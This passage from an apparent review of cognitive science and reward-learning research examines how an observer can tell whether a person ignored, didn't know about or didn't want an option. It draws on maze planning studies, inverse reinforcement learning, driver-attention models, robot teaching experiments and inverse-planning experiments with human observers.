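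The researchers then compared the theory with ten rival predictors. Two came from heuristic search, in which a planner has the whole maze in mind but explores the most promising routes first. Such a planner would encounter some obstacles more often than others, and awareness of an obstacle would be a by-product of the search. Other predictors used bottlenecks in the maze, or an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the route.

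They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed each in turn. On every measure, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most. Distance from the route mattered more for awareness ratings in the original mazes, but value-guided construal mattered most in the critical mazes, where a distant obstacle could be relevant.

These results are evidence against reading inattention as a lack of concern. All the obstacles in the mazes were equally bad to walk into, yet participants noticed some far more than others. An observer who assumed that participants didn't mind hitting the obstacles they hadn't noticed would be wrong about most of them.

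The evidence has two gaps. A memory test can't distinguish an obstacle that was never in the plan from one that the participant used and then forgot. The mazes also contained nothing like a coffee stand, so they show that people leave out obstacles but not that people leave out rewards. In the formal theory, a construal changes what the agent thinks her actions will lead to and leaves her goals as they are. The theory can still cover the coffee stand, because the commuter leaves out the fact that stopping there would get her a free coffee.

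### Shortcuts that people go on missing

In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) studied missed opportunities, which are closer to the coffee stand example. Their mazes, which Mark Ho describes in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), had blocks with notches cut into them. In the early mazes the notches were useless, and people planned as if the blocks were solid. In later mazes the notches opened up shortcuts, but people tended to keep treating the blocks as solid and went around them.

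Ho, Cohen and Griffiths propose an explanation that includes the effort of switching from one construal to another as well as the effort of representing details. Suppose a notch would save the agent three steps, but representing it takes effort equivalent to one step and switching takes effort equivalent to four. Keeping the old construal is then the better choice. If the notch saved ten steps, switching would be worthwhile. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model that included both kinds of effort accounted for people's good routes, poor routes and reaction times.

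An observer who explains choices only by rewards would have to infer that someone who took the long way around liked the longer route or disliked notches. An observer who also allows for a switching cost can infer that she wanted to arrive sooner and was using a construal that had worked before. The notches were in view throughout, so overlooking them counts as inattention, provided that participants understood they could move through them.

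Ho's essay connects the result to a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised in the 1940s. Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people don't think of this, but they accept the answer when they hear it. They already knew that a box can be tacked to a wall, but left that fact out of their plans because they were thinking of the box as a container.

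The essay also gives an example much like Rane and colleagues' story of Alice and the unlocked building. People usually plan as if buildings were solid, because walking through them is seldom useful. So someone who walks around an unlocked building may know that she could go through it.

### The effect of neighbouring obstacles

In value-guided construal, an obstacle's relevance depends on its effect on the plan, wherever it is, but human attention is less precise. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the ratings from Ho, Abel and colleagues' first two experiments and tested 35 more people while tracking their eyes. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of the two nearest to it as well, and less aware of the ones furthest away. This remained true after the researchers accounted for each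 obstacle's relevance under the theory. People can therefore include an irrelevant obstacle in a plan because it is next to a relevant one.

The 35 new participants had six seconds to plan each route and were told to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. In half of the mazes, most of the relevant obstacles were on one side. People's awareness matched the theory better in these mazes, and they reached the goal faster and by more direct routes. But in three of the mazes, participants on average paid more attention to the wrong side. Some people also tended to concentrate on one side even when both sides mattered.

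To capture this, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues adjusted the theory's predictions as if attention were a spotlight. They averaged each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. For example, if two obstacles with probabilities of 0 and 1 are each other's only neighbours, both move to 0.5. The adjusted predictions fitted people's ratings better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

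These findings depend on people's reports of their awareness, but the reports agree well with other measures. Across the obstacles in Ho, Abel and colleagues' mazes, reported awareness correlated with accuracy in the memory test (0.86) and with the chance that people uncovered an obstacle with the mouse (0.76).

Participants finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the theory's predictions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people simplify in order to plan efficiently. The researchers suggest that other factors, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed. Participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds by a route close to the best one, so the experiment could reveal little about whether poor construals lead to poor plans.

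### How can someone decide what to ignore?

It seems impossible to decide to ignore something without first considering it. For example, the program that Ho, Abel and colleagues use to generate predictions makes a plan for each of the 128 possible subsets of seven obstacles and tests it in the full maze. Anyone who could do all that could more easily plan with the full maze from the start. Ho, Abel and colleagues say that their procedure identifies the best construals and does not describe how people find them.

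Learned habits are one answer. A driver who has found over the years that parked cars on the far side rarely matter can ignore them without considering each one. Banerjee and colleagues, who also run the theory backwards to infer such habits from driving, add a habit term H to the choice of construal:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) + H(c))

In one of the simulated scenes, a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over the first of two icy patches but avoids the second, where the danger is large enough to overcome the habit. With a strong habit, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

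This formula doesn't fully answer the objection, because it still contains VOR. The driver would have to work out how useful it is to represent the ice before the habit could be outweighed. Habits solve the problem only if they replace most of that calculation. To explain how people simplify a maze they have never seen, the habits must also be general ones, such as checking the squares between themselves and the goal, rather than habits about particular objects. Spatial attention might play part of this role, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues speculate that it acts as an early filter on what people go on to consider.

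Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build a construal as they plan, rather than choosing one in advance. In their model, the agent starts with an almost empty construal and imagines following a route. At each step it checks for obstacles in the way, and if it finds one, it adds it to the construal and plans again from there. It also gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

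In the second invented maze, this agent first imagines walking straight ahead, meets the wall and adds it. If it then picks the upper gap, it reaches the goal without ever considering B, but if it picks the lower one, it meets B, adds it and turns back. So two agents with the same goal and the same view of the maze can differ, purely by chance, in whether their plans include B. Under value-guided construal, both would include it. For this sort of reason, the just-in-time model represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal did in a set of 40 randomly generated mazes.

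Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time model with value-guided construal on Ho, Abel and colleagues' data. The two did about equally well on the memory test, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The just-in-time model had a larger advantage when people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in the original mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical ones.

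They also designed a task for which the models make opposite predictions. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then took a memory test. The ball would hit some obstacles, but these didn't change which bucket it landed in. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but these made a large difference to where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that made a difference, but people better remembered the ones the ball would hit, as the just-in-time model predicts. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

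Participants in this task predicted an event rather than choosing what to do, so the result may not fully apply to plans. It still suggests that people attend to whatever comes up in the sequence of events they imagine, even when it doesn't affect the outcome. For familiar places, Chen and colleagues expect people to use both memory and imagination. For example, someone planning a walk through her home town may start with landmarks she remembers from earlier trips and add other things as she imagines the route.

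### What a lapse implies about the commuter

If people tend to consider what is useful to them, the commuter is more likely to think of the free coffee when she would like it. Suppose she considers it with probability 0.95 if she would like it and 0.55 if she is indifferent. The average is still 0.75. As before, the observer starts with even odds that she would like it. The observer then learns that she knew about the coffee but that it slipped her mind. The probability of such a lapse is:

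If she would like it: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

If she is indifferent: 1 − 0.55 = 0.45

The observer's estimate of the probability that she would like the coffee falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. If the observer learns instead that she didn't know about the coffee, the estimate stays at 50%, because in this example her tastes don't affect what she knows.

Ignorance and inattention now have different implications for her values, which changes how the observer should interpret a reminder. When her chance of considering the coffee didn't depend on her tastes, one missed coffee lowered the estimate to 31%, and taking the coffee after a reminder raised it to 70%. With the new probabilities, the estimates are 21% and 37%. Taking the coffee is still evidence that she likes it, but she probably needed the reminder, which is evidence that she doesn't.

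The size of this effect depends on how far apart the two probabilities are, which maze experiments can't measure for coffee. If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.70, learning of the lapse would lower the estimate only to 40%. Taken strictly, value-guided construal implies a probability below one half for an indifferent commuter, because an object that doesn't improve the plan isn't worth the effort of representing. The figure used here is higher, at 0.55, to allow for a sign that is hard to ignore.

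The stand's surroundings matter too. Suppose the stand is among shopfronts that the commuter never considers. Under the spotlight rule, her chances of considering it fall by half, to 0.475 and 0.275, and a lapse lowers the estimate only to 42%. If the stand is next to a departure board that she always checks, the chances rise to 0.975 and 0.775. Lapses become rarer, but each one still lowers the estimate to 10%.

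A lapse is also informative only if the coffee would have been useful for her plan at the time. If she has two minutes to catch her train, stopping at the stand wouldn't help her, however much she likes coffee. Her chance of considering it might then be 0.2 whether or not she likes coffee, so the lapse leaves the estimate at 50%. She will also leave her sister's birthday out of her plan for catching the train, though she cares far more about her sister than the train. Forgetting the birthday while planning a family dinner for the same day would be stronger evidence about how much she cares.

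If the just-in-time model is right, the observer also needs to know which route the commuter imagined. She wouldn't have thought of the coffee stand if she pictured herself going in by the other entrance, whatever her tastes. And if she ignores coffee stands out of habit, the observer needs to know how the habit began. It reflects her tastes if she stopped looking at the stands because she never liked coffee. But if she stopped because they were all too expensive, the observer can't infer from the habit whether she would enjoy a free cup.

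## Simulations that test inference from agents with known limits

A commuter who stopped looking at coffee stands may not remember why, so an observer can't always find out by asking her. In a simulation, the researcher writes the agent's rewards, beliefs and habits of attention into a program, lets it act, and shows the observer only the actions. The researcher can then measure the error in the observer's conclusions by comparing them with what was programmed.

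Simulations can't show that people behave like the simulated agents. Many simulations also give the observer the same planning model that produced the behaviour, so it only has to estimate a few numbers. An observer that fails under these conditions will probably fail with people too. Success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they may not hold for people.

### Options the agent never considered

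*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) starts with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive, flashy pack and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The plain pack was on the shelf in front of her, so she was inattentive. The model would be the same if the pack had been in a storeroom she didn't know about, because it includes only the options she chose from, not why the others were missing.

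Freedman and colleagues compare the options a simulated human considered with the options a robot assumes she considered. They set aside cases in which the human does something the robot assumed was impossible, since the robot could then detect its error and fall back on a safe default. In the remaining cases, the robot may leave out options she considered, add options she didn't, or do both. It also matters whether she considered the best option.

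They tested these mismatches in four mazes of 20 by 20 squares. The human starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and some squares contain lava. The robot knows what the goal is worth but has to infer how much the human minds lava and each extra step. She demonstrates the best route among those she considered. The robot then applies Bayes' rule with a softmax model of how she chooses, once with her real set of options and once with the wrong one, and plans a route from each result. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set, so a negative figure means the mistake helped. Each average comes from 24 runs.

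| Options the robot assumes | Did the human consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some that she considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some that she didn't consider | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some, including the best one | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others, including the best one | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually didn't make the robot's route worse. The averages come from a minority of runs, including one in the last row with a regret of almost 25.

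A false assumption can help an observer infer the right preference. Suppose a commuter never looks at the free coffee stand, but would have preferred the kiosk anyway. A reward-only observer assumes that she compared them and concludes that she prefers the kiosk. The conclusion is correct, although her behaviour gave no evidence for it.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the expected regret is exactly zero. The human might make the same choice from a small set of options as from a large one. In that case, anything the robot loses by wrongly assuming she had the large set equals what it gains by wrongly assuming she had the small one. The two mistakes therefore cancel out on average if they are equally likely.

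This result gives little reassurance to a reward-only observer, whose mistake is always to assume that the agent considered more options than she did. The theorem also requires the human to make the same choice from both sets. A commuter who would take the free coffee if she thought of it doesn't meet that condition.

The large errors in the last row occur when the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In one example, the human considered two bad routes and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's set contained her route and some shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she had rejected. Her choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long walks, when she actually disliked both. When the robot's set also included the rejected route, it correctly inferred that she disliked lava, but still inferred that she liked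 long walks.

If the robot's set includes every option the human considered, a complete reversal is normally prevented, because the set then contains a worse option that she rejected. This fails if she considered only one option, like the peanut shopper or a commuter who thinks only of the kiosk. She rejected nothing, so her choice can be the worst option in the robot's set even though the set includes everything she considered.

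The researchers drew most of the sets of options at random, which isn't how people come to overlook things. In a fifth maze they tried a more realistic bias. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where one stops. She therefore never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected it, and this one mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

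Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst errors less likely. This is reasonable if the robot has to settle on one set, but a joint model can assign a probability to each possible set, as the joint observer did in the coffee example.

The simulations are a poor guide to how confident a mistaken observer will be. When the robot's only mistake was to add options that the human hadn't considered, it tended to be too unsure. In the coffee example, the same mistake made the reward-only observer far too sure that the commuter was indifferent.

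### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

An agent may know that an option exists but be wrong about how to get it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer such mistaken beliefs from behaviour. They assume that the agent's actions would be near-optimal if the world worked as she thinks it does.

Their method has two stages. In the first, the observer watches the agent carry out tasks whose rewards it already knows, and looks for beliefs about the effects of her actions that would explain what she does. In the second, she carries out tasks whose rewards the observer doesn't know, and the observer uses those beliefs to infer the rewards.

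The first stage uses a version of the Q values from ordinary planning:

Q(s, a) = the average, over the next states s′ that the agent expects, of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R is the known reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount rate. The average is over what the agent thinks will happen next, rather than over what really happens, as it would be in an ordinary planner. The observer adjusts those expectations to maximize the probability of the agent's actions under the softmax rule, applied to the resulting Q values.

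Observing one task isn't enough to infer what an agent believes her actions do. If she is trying to reach a certain square, any behaviour makes sense if she believes that every action takes her straight there. Several tasks with different goals rule this explanation out, because she would have to believe that the same action in the same place leads to a different square in each task.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs the observer considers. They assumed that any outcome the agent expects from an action could really be produced by some available action, as if she had confused the controls. This assumption made the inferred beliefs more accurate when her beliefs weren't too far from the truth, but it requires the observer to know how the world really works.

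The researchers tested the method on simulated agents navigating a grid with badly mistaken beliefs. An IRL program that assumed the agents' beliefs were correct failed to learn the rewards. The same program learned them accurately when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. A third program estimated rewards and beliefs together, without any tasks with known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

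That last comparison supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone doesn't determine both the reward and the planner. Reddy and colleagues say their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

They then had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, although they were trying to land. Using their program, the researchers found that the players' actions were better suited to a slower version of the game, as if the players underestimated gravity.

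The program then helped the players by working out where each one expected a command to take the craft and choosing the command that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions at an average of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without it.

This is only indirect evidence that the program had identified the players' beliefs, because nobody had measured them. Players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also look as if they were playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. In that case, the method would be detecting inattention. It finds a model of the world that fits the agent's actions, but doesn't show whether the agent knows a better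 one.

The method also assumes that her beliefs stay the same while the observer is watching, which fails if a commuter discovers the free coffee on Wednesday. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several methods for imperfect agents, including this one, assume that people don't change how they act over time.

### Recovering what a driver ignores

Banerjee and colleagues carry out a similar first stage for inattention. They give the observer the driver's rewards and ask it to infer which kinds of object the driver tends to ignore. The habit term H in their model, which they add to the usefulness of a construal, is a weighted count of the objects in it:

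H(c) = λ_ice × (ice patches in c) + λ_cone × (traffic cones in c) + λ_parked × (parked cars in c)

A negative weight λ means the agent habitually ignores that kind of object, and a positive weight means it habitually attends to it. For example, with a weight of −10 on ice, a patch of ice is more likely than not to be in the plan only if including it improves the plan by more than 11 points, ten to offset the habit and one to offset the usual penalty for representing an object.

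The observer can't see the construal, so it considers every possible one:

P(actions | λ) = the sum over all construals c of P(actions | c) × P(c | λ)

The first factor is the probability that someone planning with construal c would drive this way, and the second is the probability that a driver with these habits would plan with c. The observer multiplies the results for all the trips it has seen and picks the weights that make the whole record most probable.

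In an invented scene, including a patch of ice improves a driver's plan by 12 points. She crosses the patch with probability 0.1 if her plan includes it and 0.9 if it doesn't.

| Weight on ice | Chance that the ice is in her plan | Chance that she crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| −10 | 73% | 32% |
| −12 | 27% | 68% |
| −30 | under 0.1% | 90% |
| −50 | under 0.1% | 90% |

If she crosses the ice, the odds of a weight of −12 over a weight of 0 rise almost sevenfold. But the observer can't tell a weight of −30 from one of −50, however often she drives through this scene, because she ignores the ice either way. To distinguish them, the observer would need to see her in a scene where the ice is dangerous enough to overcome the weaker habit.

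Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on their grid of ice, cones and parked cars. They drew each driver's three weights at random between −50 and 50, and recorded five trips in each of 25 scenes. The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well but often got the weight for parked cars wrong.

The scoring of the game explains why. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points and ends the trip, so the driver also misses the 100 points for reaching the goal. If a car is directly in the way, including it in the plan can therefore be worth about 200 points. Drivers with weights of −50 and 50 will both still include it and steer around it in the same way, so the observer can't tell them apart. Hitting a cone takes away only 10 points, so a habit of ignoring cones often does change the route.

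An observer can therefore learn about a habit only from situations in which the habit affects the driving. If the observer can't recover a weight, that weight may have had little effect so far, but the same driver might behave differently where the stakes are lower.

### Ignoring ice and liking ice

Banerjee and colleagues used the same simulated world to test the reward-only model, which failed to explain inattention as a liking for ice. They generated 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 on ice, 10 on cones and 0 on parked cars. They made the model's task fairly easy. They gave it the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal, and let it fit both a bonus for ice and a separate bonus for ice between two cones. They also let it adjust how reliably the driver chose good actions, how often she acted completely at random, and how much she discounted later rewards.

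The model probably failed because ignoring ice and liking it have different effects on a route. A driver who leaves ice out of her plan treats two icy gaps between cones as ordinary road, so she uses both about equally if they are equally convenient. A driver who is aware of the ice compares what she might slide into at each gap. A bonus for ice makes both gaps more attractive by the same amount, so it can't remove the difference in danger between them. The model can predict more even choices by assuming she chooses less reliably, but then it also predicts mistakes elsewhere.

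A model with a different bonus for every square of the grid could probably have come closer, but it would have been little help in predicting how the same driver would behave on a road with ice in different places.

The researchers also compared inattention with a liking for ice, rather than with indifference. Ice carries no penalty of its own, so an indifferent driver would be one who doesn't mind hitting parked cars. The reward-only model couldn't represent such a driver because they had fixed the collision penalty at its true value.

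An observer who didn't know that penalty could look at how the driver behaves where there is no ice. In an example with invented numbers, a driver who ignores ice and a driver who doesn't mind collisions are equally likely to cross an icy patch next to a parked car. When a parked car blocks a dry road, the first steers around it 95% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If the observer starts with even odds and sees a driver cross the ice and then steer around three parked cars on dry roads, the probability that she was ignoring the ice rises to 87%. Banerjee and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and they list joint inference of rewards and attention as future work.

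### Simulated drivers on real roads

Banerjee and colleagues also tested their method on traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They chose ten scenes in which a car had to interact closely with others, such as when merging onto a highway or changing lanes. In a simulator, they replaced that car with a program trained to drive, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

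To simulate inattention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the program. They measured how useful it was to see each vehicle by running the program 40 times with only that vehicle visible and averaging its rewards in the full scene. In one highway scene, the program drove almost as well when it could see only the slower vehicle ahead as when it could see everything. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it drove straight towards its destination and crashed.

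A simulated driver might tend to notice vehicles in the direction it was heading, vehicles travelling the same way as itself, or vehicles coming towards it. The researchers created 215 drivers with different weights on these three habits and recorded 80 nine-second trips for each. The observer could reliably recover a driver's weights from these 12 minutes of driving, but was less accurate with shorter records.

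The roads and surrounding traffic were real, but the drivers' inattention was simulated. The researchers used the same driving program and the same rule for choosing construals to produce and interpret the behaviour. Each simulated driver kept one construal throughout, whereas real drivers can follow more than one vehicle and shift their attention during a trip. The test shows that the calculation is feasible in complicated traffic, but not whether the habits it finds in a person would be that person's real habits.

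Because the observer knew the rewards in all of these tests, the study doesn't separate inattention from indifference. It doesn't quite separate inattention from ignorance either. Once the researchers hide a vehicle, the driving program has no information about it, just as if it were out of sight. The hiding counts as inattention because the rule for choosing which vehicle to show favours useful ones. An ignorant driver would miss vehicles because of where they were, however useful they were to know about. With enough trips, an observer might be able to use this difference to tell the two kinds of driver apart, but the study didn't include ignorant drivers.

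### Inferring attention and reward together

Two research groups took up the joint problem in 2026, using a simpler model of attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding it through the movement. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

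Their model gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, a weight θ for how much she cares about it and a number β for how consistently she attends to it while teaching:

P(movement) ∝ exp(the sum over features of β × θ × the amount of that feature in the movement)

The weights appear only as the product β × θ. This product is 0 if she is indifferent to the laptop (θ = 0), and also if she cares a great deal about it but isn't attending to it (β = 0). Her demonstrations will look the same either way, so more of them won't distinguish the two cases.

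Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for people who choose between two items, such as when judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Votes can split evenly because the items are close in value, or because a large difference between them is hidden. Without further assumptions, no number of votes can separate how much people value the items from how much attention they paid and which item they would pick by default.

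Uneven attention can also cause a standard model that assumes equal attention to rank items in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People usually choose the better item in every pair, but they attend to the difference between B and C ten times as closely as to the difference between A and C. They therefore choose B over C much more consistently than they choose A over C. As a result, the model gives B the highest score, although most people choose A over B.

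Researchers who want to separate attention from value therefore need evidence besides the choices. Xing suggests response times, and looks at an earlier experiment in which 25 people decided which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, compared with almost none from a single choice. But the experiment didn't include large differences that were hard to notice. Someone who overlooks a difference may answer quickly because there seems to be nothing to think about, or slowly because the items seem equal.

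Merker and colleagues use a reminder instead. Their robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the teacher were controlling them. It then tells her, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. If she had been inattentive, the new demonstrations should keep the cup away from the laptop, whereas if she is indifferent, the distance should keep varying. When the robot combines the two sets of demonstrations, it assumes she attended to the laptop only in the second.

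In simulation, the researchers gave the robot ten demonstrations by a teacher who ignored one or two of four features, followed by up to five more on the features it asked about. The robot generally learned the teacher's rewards faster than robots that asked about features at random. The advantage was small when the ignored feature was height above the table, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

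They also had 12 people teach a real robot arm. Participants gave demonstrations after the robot named the feature it was unsure about, after it showed them what it had learned so far, or with no guidance. Only naming the feature improved the learned rewards on average, and only slightly, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The improvement also depended on the robot's assumption about where people were attending. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations made the learned rewards slightly worse. When the researchers applied it in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

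Neither test shows that a reminder can identify indifference. In the simulations with irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, the researchers asked a language model which features a typical person would care about, and removed the others before the robot looked for gaps. In the experiment with people, they told participants to care about all four features and repeated this before each condition. The instructions also ruled out ignorance. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters.

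*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements, which take less effort. The robot keeps what it has learned about features that the teacher handled consistently, and starts afresh on those she seems to have neglected. It assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have a value near zero. It then picks pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and tells her what to compare. In simulation, this way of using the earlier demonstrations did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, using the demonstrations this way and telling teachers what to compare each significantly improved what the robot learned.

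The robot still doesn't infer indifference from behaviour. If the language model classifies the apple as irrelevant, the robot starts by treating the teacher as indifferent to it. When the teacher then compares two movements by their distance from the laptop, the robot treats her answer as depending on the laptop alone, so she can't use these answers to correct it if she does want the cup kept away from the apple.

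The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an observer can test whether a given reward is consistent with the choices of agents who must spend effort to get information. Even if that reward passes the test, other rewards may fit the same choices. A commuter who never checks the price at the new stand may have little interest in better coffee, or she may find it too much trouble to stop and read the sign.

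## Experiments on adults and language models as observers

People often judge whether someone didn't know about an option, didn't think of it or didn't want it. To study these judgments, psychologists ask participants to observe an agent moving through a simple scene and say what it wants and knows. They then compare the participants' answers with those of an inverse planning model given the same moves. Close agreement suggests that people weigh the evidence much as the model does. It doesn't show that the participants or the model would be right about real people, because the researchers chose the paths the agents follow.

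### A walk past the food truck

In their 2009 inverse planning models, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assumed that the agent could see everything. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their agent is a hungry student. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and comes back to the Korean one.

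The 16 participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, although the Mexican truck never appeared. They also thought he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped straight away, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the far spot. A reward-only observer has to assume that he knew all along the Lebanese truck was there, so it cannot explain why he walked there and back.

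His detour is evidence about his desires and beliefs together. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 6 to him, a Mexican lunch is worth 10, and each leg of the detour subtracts 1. He gets 6 if he stays. If he goes to look, he gets 9 if the Mexican truck is there and 4 if it isn't, so looking is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of finding it is above 40%. If a Mexican lunch is worth 20 to him, a chance above 13% is enough. An observer who knows that he thought he was unlikely to find the truck should therefore conclude that he likes Mexican food a lot.

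Baker and colleagues' model makes this inference with a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds to the ordinary kind a description of what the agent sees and how his beliefs change. For a single step, the formula is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The observer starts with a prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. The situation determines the student's view V, which updates his beliefs to B₁. He then chooses an action A based on B₁ and D, according to the softmax rule.

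The researchers compared this joint model with three other models. One assumed that the student knew where every truck was, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third predicted ratings from cues such as whether he was moving towards a truck, without using mental states. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings across 73 scenes. The researchers tested each model on scenes they hadn't used to fit it.

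| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Assuming that the student had full knowledge made the model worse at predicting people's judgments of both what he wanted and what he believed. So an observer who cares only about an agent's desires still needs to consider the agent's beliefs.

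The results for beliefs are less decisive, because movement cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the joint model did. The cue model needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, though, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The joint model's high correlation with desire ratings mostly reflects differences between types of scene. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers accounted for type, the joint model's predictions for individual scenes no longer helped to predict those ratings.

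In a second experiment, 176 people saw the agent's path but not the food carts he was choosing between. They knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, he sees the cart in the north, goes to look at the one in the west, and returns to the north. Nearly everyone worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west. He would have had no reason to leave the north cart if it had been Afghani and open, and he would have gone on to check the east if he had not found the Afghani cart closed in the west. Across all scenes, the joint model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, and no rival model's correlation exceeded 0.63.

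These experiments show that people can separate ignorance from lack of desire, but they can't show whether people recognise inattention, because the model assumes that the agent registers everything in his line of sight. Participants also learned in training what the agent could see, and the display marked the visible area as he moved. Without that assumption, the student's path could also mean that he walked past the Korean truck while reading his phone, looked up once he was behind the building, and turned back for the Korean lunch he had wanted from the start. The researchers also excluded five scenes from the analysis because no rational agent would have taken those paths, but a lapse of attention might explain some of them.

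### A doughnut shop too far

In one of their experiments, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words why the agent who set out for a vegetarian café ended up in a doughnut shop. A second doughnut shop is slightly closer to where the agent starts, so an agent who wanted doughnuts all along would have gone farther than necessary. Writing their own explanations let participants mention ones that a researcher's list might have left out.

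The 31 people who saw this path didn't know what the agent liked or knew. Some suggested that the agent wanted a doughnut but "did not know there was a closer location". Others thought the agent preferred the doughnuts at the farther shop, or had given in to temptation on the way to the café. Another 40 people saw an agent reach the café by a long route that led past a closed noodle shop. One explanation was that the agent had been heading for the noodles and found out too late that the shop was closed.

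The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared them with the explanations that their model ranked highest. For both paths, the top three explanations were the same for people and the model, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation can explain the agent's choice only if the café is attractive enough for the agent to set out for it, but not so attractive that the agent can resist the doughnuts up close.

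In an earlier experiment, 120 people saw the same two paths after learning that the agent had accurate knowledge and watching it go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The comparison suggests that people are less likely to explain the agent's choice by ignorance when they know that it has accurate knowledge. But the difference may also come from the earlier trips to the café, or from having participants rate ready-made explanations instead of writing their own.

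Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people an agent who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Of these participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, and the model gave that preference a probability of 59%. The margin of error was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split, but that would still be far from what a simple tally of choices would predict, since the tally favours doughnuts.

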